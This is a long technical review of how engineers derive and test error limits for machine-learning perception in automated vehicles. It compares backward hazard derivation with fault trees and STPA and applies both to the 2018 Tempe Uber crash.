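*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* models driving as random switches between situations with and without a hazard that requires braking. The perception system may fail to detect the hazard for a while, and the driving policy, which includes any safety monitor, may respond wrongly even when perception is correct. The model gives the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of continuous driving.

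| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour during hazards | 1.2% | just over 2% |

The serious accidents in the second row amount to about 1.3 per million hours. A manufacturer aiming for at most one severe crash per million hours would exceed its budget through planning failures alone, even with a perfect detector. If the policy failed a tenth as often, it would use about 13% of the budget and leave the rest for other causes.

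The results in the two rows show that planning needs its own share of the budget, but they are weak evidence that perception matters less. In the perception runs, the car always notices the hazard after a short delay, averaging 0.8 to 2.9 seconds depending on the situation, and cannot crash before then. Even if it met only ten hazards an hour, it would overlook about 90 of them in 9,100 hours, so nearly all of these misses must be harmless in the model. But in the worked example, failing to brake for just under two seconds at the wrong moment is enough to cause a crash.

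The paper recommends this kind of model for early design, when engineers have to divide the permitted failures between subsystems. The model can also show which probabilities need careful measurement. When perception and planning could both fail, changing the probability of an overlooked hazard from one in a million to one in 10,000 barely affected the total, because failures of the policy after correct detection accounted for most of it. Measuring that probability precisely would be worthwhile only if the policy were much better or an overlooked hazard more dangerous.

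### Misses and false alarms

The calculations by Pai, by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, and by Oboril and colleagues all leave out false alarms. Pai assumes that nothing else near the taxiway looks like a "No Entry" sign, and admits this makes the requirements too optimistic. For the simplified car that Vaicenavicius and colleagues analyse, unnecessary braking is only a nuisance because there is no other traffic. They note that in real traffic it could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and propose modelling how closely other vehicles follow and how they brake.

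Oboril and colleagues have a better reason. On the motorways they studied, a false alarm that causes full braking for one second leads to a severe crash only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away at 130 km/h, a gap of about half a second. They judge such cases to matter much less than misses. That judgement may not hold in dense city traffic, where the Zoox vehicles' hard braking contributed to injuries.

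Leaving out false alarms is risky because developers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Pai's confirmation logic shows this trade-off. In an invented example, the network misses a sign in 10% of images and reports one in 5% of images that contain none. Each flight includes two taxi operations with ten minutes of images without signs, which makes about 980 groups of 12 images. If all errors are independent, changing the number of detections needed for confirmation has the following effect.

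| Detections needed | Highest miss rate within the budget | Unconfirmed signs per 10,000 | False alerts per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 0.03 | 180 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0.5 | 11 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 5.4 | 0.5 |

The budget for unconfirmed signs is 2 per 10,000. The safety assessment also classes a false alert as a minor failure, which allows at most 4 false alerts per 1,000 four-hour flights, even if detection uses the whole allowance. No setting meets both limits. At the intended setting of six required detections, the network stays within the budget for unconfirmed signs and easily satisfies Pai's requirement on misses, but it produces almost three times the allowed number of false alerts. Requiring seven detections brings false alerts within the limit but leaves almost three times the allowed number of signs unconfirmed.

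False alarms are difficult to control here because the aircraft spends far more time away from signs than near them. Even if the false detection rate per image looks low, the detector has hundreds of chances per flight to produce a false alert. An analyst therefore needs a separate budget for each kind of error and has to check both at the same threshold.

If no threshold works, the developers need a better network or more evidence for each decision. A faster camera would provide more images in the same 1.2 seconds, and the binomial formula would predict fewer errors of both kinds. But images taken closer together are more alike, so the real improvement would probably be smaller than predicted.

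## Testing the trained component against its requirement

The detector's requirement now consists of a pattern, such as 19 or more misses in 150 frames, and a limit on how often that pattern may occur. To check it, developers run the detector on data. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose doing this separately for groups of conditions that affect what the sensor records, such as the type of vehicle ahead, the road layout and the weather. Developers gather recordings for each group, add synthetic data where they need it, and count how often the detector produces the dangerous pattern. They then weight each result by how often the group occurs:

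rate of the pattern = Σ P(pattern in group g) × rate at which group g occurs

Salay and colleagues worked through a small example with PointPillars and KITTI, a public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe. They divided approaches to a stopped car into ordinary scenes and crowded ones, which had more than 10 objects within 40 m. They tested PointPillars on single frames, then used the binomial formula to calculate the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames.

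| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on the probability of the pattern | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the group's share of approaches | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, although the detector missed vehicles slightly less often in them. With only three misses in 67 crowded frames, the true miss rate is very uncertain, and the formula greatly magnifies that uncertainty. If the same 4.5% miss rate had come from 1,479 crowded frames, the upper limit for the pattern in crowded scenes would have been about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the total would have fallen to about a ninth of its value.

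A developer with a limited budget should therefore record more examples from groups that are common enough to matter and poorly measured. Recording a rare group more often than it occurs on the road does not distort the total, because the group weights come from separate data.

### Choosing the groups

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives the groups from the hazard. Its example is a self-parking car that may fail to detect an object in its way. The paper uses a fault tree to trace the events involved, then lists the measurable conditions that affect each one. For instance, detection depends on light, rain, fog and snow, while braking depends on the road surface. Each condition has numerical boundaries, so rain counts as light below 0.25 cm an hour and heavy from 0.77 cm.

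Even a short list of conditions produces many groups. Their table has two levels of vehicle lighting, five of ambient light, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed, which makes 1,350 combinations. Some rarely occur, but developers will still have to merge many of the others, and a merged group can hide conditions in which the detector performs badly.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the boundaries automatically by fitting decision trees to simulation results. Engineers need to check the resulting rules. In the published example, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the safe range. Another rule, for the same light and sun angle, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it unless the rain is very heavy.

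### Whether developers need to know the triggers

Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that developers need not know what triggers each error, because these tests count every dangerous pattern regardless of its cause. ISO 21448 still requires developers to look for triggering conditions and evaluate how the system responds to them. Developers who know a trigger can estimate its risk, change the system to reduce that risk, and test the change in scenarios where the trigger occurs.

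Developers also have a statistical reason to look for triggers. Suppose nearly all of a detector's dangerous misses in rain involve lorries throwing up spray, and such lorries appear in 1% of the rainy approaches in the test data. If the cars later move to a motorway where the share is 10%, the rate of dangerous misses in the rain group could rise almost tenfold without any change in the detector or the weather. A developer who knew about the spray would have made it a separate group. Developers therefore need to know enough about likely causes to choose good groups, though they don't need to know the cause of each miss.

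### How many samples a test needs

Pai calculates a sample size for the network that looks for "No Entry" signs. The network may miss the sign in at most 10% of images, and the safety budget runs out at 12.4%. Pai sets the tolerance ε, the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate, at half of that gap, or 0.012. The probability δ of a larger difference must be no more than 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, then gives

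n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.601 / 0.000288

which rounds up to 26,393 independent images. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is very unlikely to exceed 11.2%.

The tolerance affects the required sample size far more than the confidence does. Halving the tolerance quadruples the sample to about 105,600, while reducing δ to one in a million does not quite double it. Pai points out that the inequality is conservative because it makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. The usual normal approximation would require only about 6,800 images at a 10% miss rate.

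Both figures assume independent images, which consecutive video frames are not. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, and usually gives the same answer for two images taken a tenth of a second apart. With 12 images per sign, 26,393 images could come from about 2,200 encounters. If the network's answers never varied within an encounter, the test would contain only 2,200 independent samples. The tolerance would then widen to 4.2 percentage points, so a network with a measured rate of 10% could have a true rate of 14.2%, well over the budget.

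Real images fall between these extremes. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of images per encounter and r is the correlation between their results. If r were 0.5, the 26,393 images would be worth about 4,060 independent ones.

For MoSAFE's requirement, the natural unit is a whole approach, because each approach either contains the dangerous pattern or does not. If n independent approaches contain no such pattern, the developer can conclude with error probability δ that its true probability is at most α, provided that

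n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, this is about 3/α. Testing against the invented budget of one dangerous pattern in ten million approaches would therefore require 30 million approaches without a dangerous pattern, or three million hours of driving at ten approaches an hour. Salay and colleagues needed only 1,546 frames because they inferred the probability of the pattern from single misses, but their result depends on the misses being independent.

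### Whether a target holds in other conditions

A detector can meet its target in the conditions where developers tuned it and fail elsewhere. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with the PointPillars network. They trained four copies of the network for each of two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and kept a detection only if at least three of the four copies produced it. They calculated two measures of uncertainty: how much the copies' estimates of the car's position and size varied, and how uncertain their predictions were that a car was present. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

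The target limited wrong detections, meaning boxes that do not match a real car closely enough. On average, they could make up at most 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the accepted detections in a frame. Patel and Jung also tried looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They chose each threshold on data from one condition, using a method that guarantees the limit there with 95% probability if the data are independent. They then tested whether the limit still held when they applied the same threshold to another condition. The conditions were near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and the two datasets with their separately trained detectors.

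When frames were treated as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer. At the 1% limit, one of the transfers from nuScenes to KITTI failed every time, and some changes of distance failed on some random splits of the data. Rain caused failures only at the looser limits. In one case, a threshold chosen in clear weather for the 10% limit let through 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not reveal this increase, since it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856.

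Transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. This makes the detector almost useless for braking, because each correct detection it rejects is a car that the planner does not receive. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects, the kind that backward hazard analysis derives when the unsafe behaviour is a lack of braking.

They then repeated the analysis, treating each recording, such as a 20-second nuScenes scene, as one independent unit. Just 5 of the 240 tests gave a definite answer, and all five showed only that the 10% limit was met. There were too few recordings to settle the rest. At the 1% limit, each condition needs at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The part of nuScenes they used has 150 scenes, only 24 of them in daylight rain.

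The results from frames therefore suggest failures but do not establish them. The failures mostly persisted when Patel and Jung kept all frames from one recording on the same side of the split, so simple leakage between the two sets is unlikely to explain them. The study appeared in October 2026 but used a detector design from 2019, and its nuScenes networks received only half the usual training, so its error rates are weak evidence about current cars. The numbers of recordings needed apply to any detector, because they depend only on the limit and the required confidence.

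### How the result enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Salay and colleagues provide a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), for the part of this argument that connects a perception component to the whole vehicle. Its top claim is an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. The claims below it cover each hazardous pattern and are broken down into the three factors of the crash rate described earlier. These steps are all calculations, so test results and other evidence directly support only the lowest-level claims.

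The claims in their example of a stopped car have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Missed detections cannot cause a crash unless there are at least 14 | Backward derivation |
| The miss rate per frame is at most 6.7% in ordinary scenes and 11.0% in crowded ones | Test data |
| The binomial formula gives the probability of 14 or more misses | Assumption that misses are independent |
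| The car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m | Assumption, meant to be cautious |
| Every approach with 14 or more misses ends in a crash | Assumption, deliberately cautious |
| The rest of the driving system works as designed | Assumption |
| Hazards missing from the analysis add little risk | Left open, with no figure |

The backward derivation supports the claim that the pattern covers every dangerous sequence of misses, and testing the detector cannot replace that derivation. Salay and colleagues suggest checking it by simulating random approaches and confirming that every approach that ends in a crash contains the pattern.

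Multiplying the figures gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or about one every 126 hours at ten frames a second. With the larger sample of crowded scenes imagined earlier, the limit would be about one every 1,100 hours. No manufacturer could accept either rate, but most of the assumptions exaggerate the risk. The exception is the assumption that misses are independent, which could make the estimate too low.

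### What the guidance requires

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors in AI components. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. According to Patel and Jung, the specification requires developers to identify when a component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input range, and to report this to those responsible for the larger system. For example, a detector might meet its requirements in clear weather but not in rain. The specification also treats training and test data as lacking independence when a frame in one is nearly identical to a frame in the other.

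The specification came out in December 2024. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, so developers should expect its requirements to change. The two preliminary projects named as successors are listed as abandoned, and the first edition was still the published version in mid-2026.

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning assurance, requires developers to verify the trained model against its safety requirements on data kept out of development. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the results become evidence in the safety case. AMLAS is not a standard. Patel and Jung were still citing the 2021 version in October 2026.

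### When the component misses its limit

Before changing anything, developers should find out whether the detector performed badly or the sample was too small. In the KITTI example, keeping the car away from crowded scenes would reduce the estimated risk by 89%, but testing more crowded frames might reduce the estimate by nearly as much. Patel and Jung advise treating a condition with an inconclusive result as unverified until there are enough recordings.

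If the detector is too weak, the developers can retrain it, replace it or combine it with others that make different mistakes. They can also adjust its threshold for a particular condition, but then the car has to recognise that condition while driving. The detector already estimates distance, but recognising rain requires a separate signal, and the safety budget has to cover that signal's errors too.

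Another option is to make the rest of the car more tolerant of misses. In the worked example, the shortest dangerous interruption is √(7g)/3 seconds, where g is the gap the car leaves when it stops. Increasing the gap from 5 m to 8 m raises this from 1.97 to 2.49 seconds, and the threshold from 19 misses to 24. This may be much cheaper than improving the network, although a car that stops 8 m short will take up more road in a queue.

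The manufacturer can also restrict where and when the car drives itself, which changes the weights as well as the list of groups. If the car avoids busy roads because its detector performs badly there, it will meet fewer crowded scenes but perhaps more of something else on the alternative routes. If none of these measures is enough, the remaining option is to give the detector a larger share of the safety budget and another component a smaller one.

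### When to derive the limit again

Retraining a detector doesn't change the limit it has to meet, though some other changes do. In Salay and colleagues' template, only the claims about the detector's error rates need new evidence, and the limits above them follow by calculation. The developers can reuse the same test data, but if they keep choosing the version that scores best on those data, the scores will gradually become too optimistic.

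| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Test every group again |
| New camera or laser scanner | Make new recordings, test again and check the detection range |
| New frame rate | Convert seconds to frames again (at 20 frames a second, 1.97 seconds is 39 frames instead of 19) |
| New tracker logic | Derive the detector's pattern again from the tracker's |
| New planner, brakes or stopping gap | Derive everything again from the vehicle's behaviour |
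| New roads, speeds or weather | Add situations and groups, and update their weights |
| New target for the crash rate | Recalculate the limit but keep the patterns |

In practice, requirements often fall behind such changes. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people from 13 automotive companies and three research institutes between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that have become outdated, incomplete or inconsistent and will eventually have to be corrected. They say it builds up mainly because models, sensors and standards change faster than the documents that describe them. One interviewee observed that "even the same hardware can behave differently because of new software".

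Several of the problems they describe would directly affect a derived limit. Sensor upgrades change the range or resolution that earlier requirements assumed, and teams may postpone recalibrating the software that combines the sensor data. Retrained models arrive faster than teams can verify them. Risk scores change with the analysis tools, and Euro NCAP's safety tests are increasingly adapted to individual countries, so teams have to maintain several versions of a requirement at once.

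A machine-learning engineer said that a new model may get worse in one respect if it improves in a more important one. That is reasonable when errors are combined into a single weighted total, but it could break a limit set for one group. If a new detector halves its dangerous misses in dry weather and doubles them in snow, the total may improve even though the detector exceeds its limit for snow. Developers therefore need to check the errors in each group against that group's limit before every release.

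Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue checks, updating the safety case with each retraining cycle, and recording which versions of the requirements, data and model belong together. For a derived limit, that record should also include the tracker, the planner and the vehicle parameters used to derive it, so that a change to any of them flags the limit as out of date.

Their study shows that practitioners recognise the problem, but it does not show how common the problem is or whether it has caused accidents. The interviews focused on the Swedish car industry, and some of the categories are based on little evidence. For example, the category for verification made obsolete by new computing hardware is supported only by one remark about a future move to quantum computers.

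## Comparing the method with fault trees and STPA

Two established techniques, fault tree analysis and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also start from an unwanted outcome and look for its possible causes. Backward hazard analysis takes this backward reasoning from fault tree analysis, along with its diagrams and much of its arithmetic. STPA covers matters that the derivation of error limits leaves out, especially the people who supervise an automated vehicle and the organisations that put it on the road.

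### Ordinary fault trees

A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top, such as "the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle". The analyst lists its immediate causes and joins them with gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way and stops at basic events whose probability can be estimated.

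Suppose the car fails to brake if its brakes fail, or if its camera and laser scanner both lose the vehicle ahead. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event: the brakes alone, and the two sensors together. If the brakes fail in one approach in 100 million, and each sensor independently loses the vehicle in one approach in 10,000, the total is

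10⁻⁸ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴) = 2 × 10⁻⁸

or two approaches in 100 million.

A node in an ordinary fault tree is an event that either happens or does not, which suits a burst brake line but not a detector. In 94% of 56-frame approaches, a detector that misses 5% of frames at random will miss the vehicle at least once. It will miss the vehicle 24 or more times, the threshold for the driving software that Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested, in fewer than one approach in ten quadrillion. The tree's result therefore depends almost entirely on which of these events the analyst means by "loses the vehicle".

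MoSAFE keeps the direction, gates and probabilities of a fault tree, including the usual shortcut of ignoring rare combinations when several inputs can be faulty. However, each node is a pattern of errors over time. The analyst derives each link from a model of the component, instead of judging which causes belong under an event as in an ordinary fault tree, so a colleague can check the link by calculation or in simulation. The tree can also mark where the analyst replaced an exact pattern with a larger, simpler one, a feature Czarnecki and Kuwajima have not seen in earlier fault trees.

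The method still requires judgement, because analysts choose the hazards and decide what the models leave out. If they omit the confirmation delay from a tracker model, for example, the derivation will look sound but give the wrong error limit.

An ordinary fault tree could express the same count of misses with a voting gate, which requires at least a given number of its inputs to occur. The analyst could draw one basic event per frame and require 24 of the 56. That tree would have about 4.4 quadrillion minimal cut sets, and the usual calculation would treat the frames as independent. MoSAFE treats the whole pattern as a single event, whose rate developers can measure directly.

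### Fault trees with components and time

Several extensions of fault trees resemble MoSAFE more closely. Component fault trees give each component its own small tree, with failures entering and leaving through the component's inputs and outputs, so engineers can reuse the tree in another system. In HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), which dates from the late 1990s, engineers note how failures inside each component or at its inputs produce failures at its output, and a program combines these notes into a fault tree for the whole system.

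*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* extends component fault trees to ML components by adding "deficiencies". A deficiency combines a weakness, such as a detector's poor performance in the dark, with a condition that triggers it, such as a pedestrian crossing at night. Zeller used the extended trees to analyse two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, for a small rover that measures distances with ultrasound and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The cut sets showed where the design lacked a safeguard. One model covered both broken parts and inadequate performance.

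When Zeller presented this work in 2023, there was no way to assign probabilities to the deficiencies. A hazardous error pattern could help provide them. The engineer would place "24 or more misses in 56 frames" at the detector's output and attach the rate measured in testing.

Dynamic and temporal fault trees represent time through their gates. A priority-AND gate, for example, requires its inputs to occur in a set order, so it can represent a backup that breaks before it is needed. This works well for a few events whose order matters, but it is awkward for a detector whose output may change ten times a second.

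| Method | What a node describes | Where the links come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault tree | An event that happens or does not | The analyst's judgement |
| Component fault tree | A failure at a component's input or output | Judgement, one component at a time |
| HiP-HOPS | A failure at a component's input or output | Engineers' notes, assembled by a program |
| Dynamic or temporal fault tree | An event, with gates for order or timing | The analyst's judgement |
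| MoSAFE | A class of error sequences | Derivation from component models |

### STPA applied to a failure to brake

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Its developers argue that an accident can happen even when every part works, if the system as a whole is badly controlled. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, gives the example of a spacecraft lander. Its leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software registered these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the lander crashed. The software had met its requirements, because they did not mention the false signals.

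*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps, which *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains for practitioners. For the failure to brake, the steps might go as follows.

1. Define the purpose. The loss is death or injury. The hazard is that the car gets too close to an object ahead to stop, and the matching constraint is that it must always keep enough distance.
2. Model the control structure. The planner controls the brakes and receives feedback from the detector, the tracker and the speed sensor. In a test car, a human operator supervises the planner. The company trains the operator, decides how many people sit in the car and approves the software, and a regulator may control the company through permits.
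3. Identify unsafe control actions for every controller, human or not.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action could occur.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four types of unsafe action for step 3. The examples in the table apply them to a planner and its supervisor.

| Type | Planner | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does not brake for a stopped vehicle | Does not brake when the planner fails to |
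| Given when unsafe | Brakes hard on an empty road with a car close behind | Presses the accelerator while the planner is braking correctly |
| Too early or too late | Brakes when full braking is no longer enough | Waits for a warning that comes too late |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Releases the brakes before the car has stopped | Hands back control with the vehicle still ahead |

The planner's column looks much like the list that MoSAFE produces with guide words, and "releases the brakes before the car has stopped" describes the interrupted braking in the worked example. The methods differ at step 4, where a backward derivation traces the interruption to the detector and calculates how many missed frames could cause it, while an STPA team asks more broadly why the planner might release the brakes. The detector may have lost the vehicle, the engineers may have written a rule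 that releases the brakes whenever two sensors disagree, or the brakes may not have carried out the command.

This makes STPA better at finding missing or mistaken requirements. MoSAFE checks the intended behaviour only for the situations and rules that the analyst has modelled. Its published version also excludes foreseeable misuse, and its safety-case template does not cover a human driver. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say a driver-assistance system would need an analysis of how the driver and the system interact.

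STPA can correctly find that "the planner releases the brakes too soon", but its four steps do not produce the numbers a detector's developers need for testing. They need a number of missed frames and a limit on how often that many may be missed.

It is also hard to judge whether an STPA analysis is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A backward derivation has a clearer test of completeness for the one hazard it covers, because the error pattern must contain every dangerous sequence the model allows.

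### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The facts below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Applying the two methods to these facts is an illustration. It relies on knowing how the crash happened, so it cannot show that either method would have predicted it.

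The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
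| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

**Working backward from the lack of braking.** The software was designed to treat a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking within the same limits could still prevent the collision. If an obstacle stays in the lane and there is no way around it, waiting a second can only make the collision harder to prevent. So the car would never brake hard by itself for such an obstacle if it recognised it too late to avoid it within those limits.

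This rule would fail MoSAFE's check of the intended behaviour if the analyst included obstacles that the car recognises late. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 22 m from the point where it hit Herzberg and needed about 21 m to stop. Immediate full braking might have stopped it just short of her. Even with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at less than 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

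The next step is to find how late a correct prediction could arrive and still let the car stop. Within the software's own limits, the car needed about 41 m to stop from 44 mph, and it was that far from the point of impact roughly 2.2 seconds before the collision. The hazardous error pattern at the planner's input is therefore a predicted path that stays out of the car's lane until less than 2.2 seconds remain, as it did in this crash.

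Two kinds of error in the classifier, one component further back, could produce this pattern. Whenever the classification changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions, so it often treated the object as stationary. When the classification stayed the same but was wrong, it treated Herzberg as a vehicle or bicycle moving along the next lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from speeds observed while it continuously classified the object as a pedestrian.

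A limit on missed detections would not have helped, because the system kept detecting the pedestrian. The requirement would have had to cover sequences of classifications, for instance by limiting how often a crossing pedestrian may lack a stable, correct classification at the deadline. The analysis also suggests a remedy that is easier than improving the classifier. If the path predictor keeps an object's history when its label changes, it can tolerate many more changes. Uber made this change after the crash, and also allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permit when braking can only reduce the impact. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its newer software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is before the 2.2-second deadline, but it is Uber's own estimate for a crash it already knew about.

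STPA examines the whole control structure, so an STPA team would also ask why the operator did not brake. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The road was lit, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

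The software relied on the operator to handle emergencies but did not warn her when it began to suppress braking. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber had introduced the suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. It had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

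The company is the next controller up. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more test vehicles. It reasoned that a new tablet had made the second person's job, labelling events, simple enough for the driver to do. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's videos. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. Arizona, at the level above the company, did not require a safety-focused application before testing.

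The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Several of Uber's decisions had understandable reasons, but together they left one distracted person as the only protection in an emergency. STPA is meant to find unsafe interactions like this one, which a derivation that ends at the classifier would not reveal. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors.

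The derivation could still have shown that the system relied on the operator. The suppression rule may be acceptable if the analyst assumes an alert operator, but it is unacceptable if the analyst assumes no intervention, because the software then has to stop the car by itself. The analyst would need STPA or a human-factors study to judge whether it is reasonable to assume alertness in someone who, like this operator, had already driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

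Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it. Either method could therefore have started from that situation.

### STPA for learned systems

STPA takes a lot of expert time. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to reduce it by using a language model, GPT-4o. Their example was a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which they chose because it seems harmless. The model helped them list 20 groups with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with people deciding how finely to separate them.

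They say they would not otherwise have thought of some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. The later steps also exposed a weakness in their safeguards. They had added a dashboard to monitor the app, but nobody had to look at it regularly, and an operator might start ignoring its alerts.

Hong and colleagues' position paper has one worked example, which produced no error limits. They did not compare the model's list of hazards with one made by safety experts, so it is unclear how many important hazards the model missed. They examined safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards, and they warn that developers without safety training may accept a superficial analysis. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4o and would probably do better, but someone would still have to decide which of a thousand hazards matter.

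STPA normally examines separate control actions, but a neural-network controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) may turn sensor readings directly into motor commands. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead divide the mission into phases, list unsafe actions for each phase, and look for their causes by running the controller under disturbances.

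The test case was a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. The flight had three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance.

| Wind speed | Successful flights past one tree |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90% of flights with three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s.

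That conclusion seems too generous. The drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m even without wind, and their analysis lists this as a hazard. The flight paths they show come from 20 flights per condition. If the 95% figure also comes from 20 flights, it represents one failure, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. They added windy stages to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later paper.

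RL-STPA is useful where backward hazard analysis has no readable interface to work with. It produces a range of conditions in which the policy seems to perform acceptably, much like the safety envelope for end-to-end driving models. Its proposed disturbances include sensor delays of up to five frames, but the published tests varied only wind and obstacles, so they do not show how long an error must last to become dangerous.

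### Guide words and forward analysis

Other methods analyse the learned component's internals or start from its output. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents HILLS, which applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the ML model, and the model's internal functions. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" in the camera data flow can lead to an erratic path. At the development level, labelling mistakes can lead to inaccurate predictions. Engineers can therefore use HILLS to find causes that a backward derivation never reaches. However, HILLS treats time coarsely, since the published tables distinguish a temporary loss of camera data from a permanent one but give no limit on how long a temporary loss can last before it matters.

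Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapt guide words to perception and illustrate their approach with automated lane keeping. They look for a "hazardous internal system state", in which the car's model of its surroundings differs significantly from reality. The planner has no other model to check against, so it may act correctly on false information. They cite misclassification in the Tempe crash as an example of such errors spreading to path prediction. A backward derivation could help determine which differences are significant.

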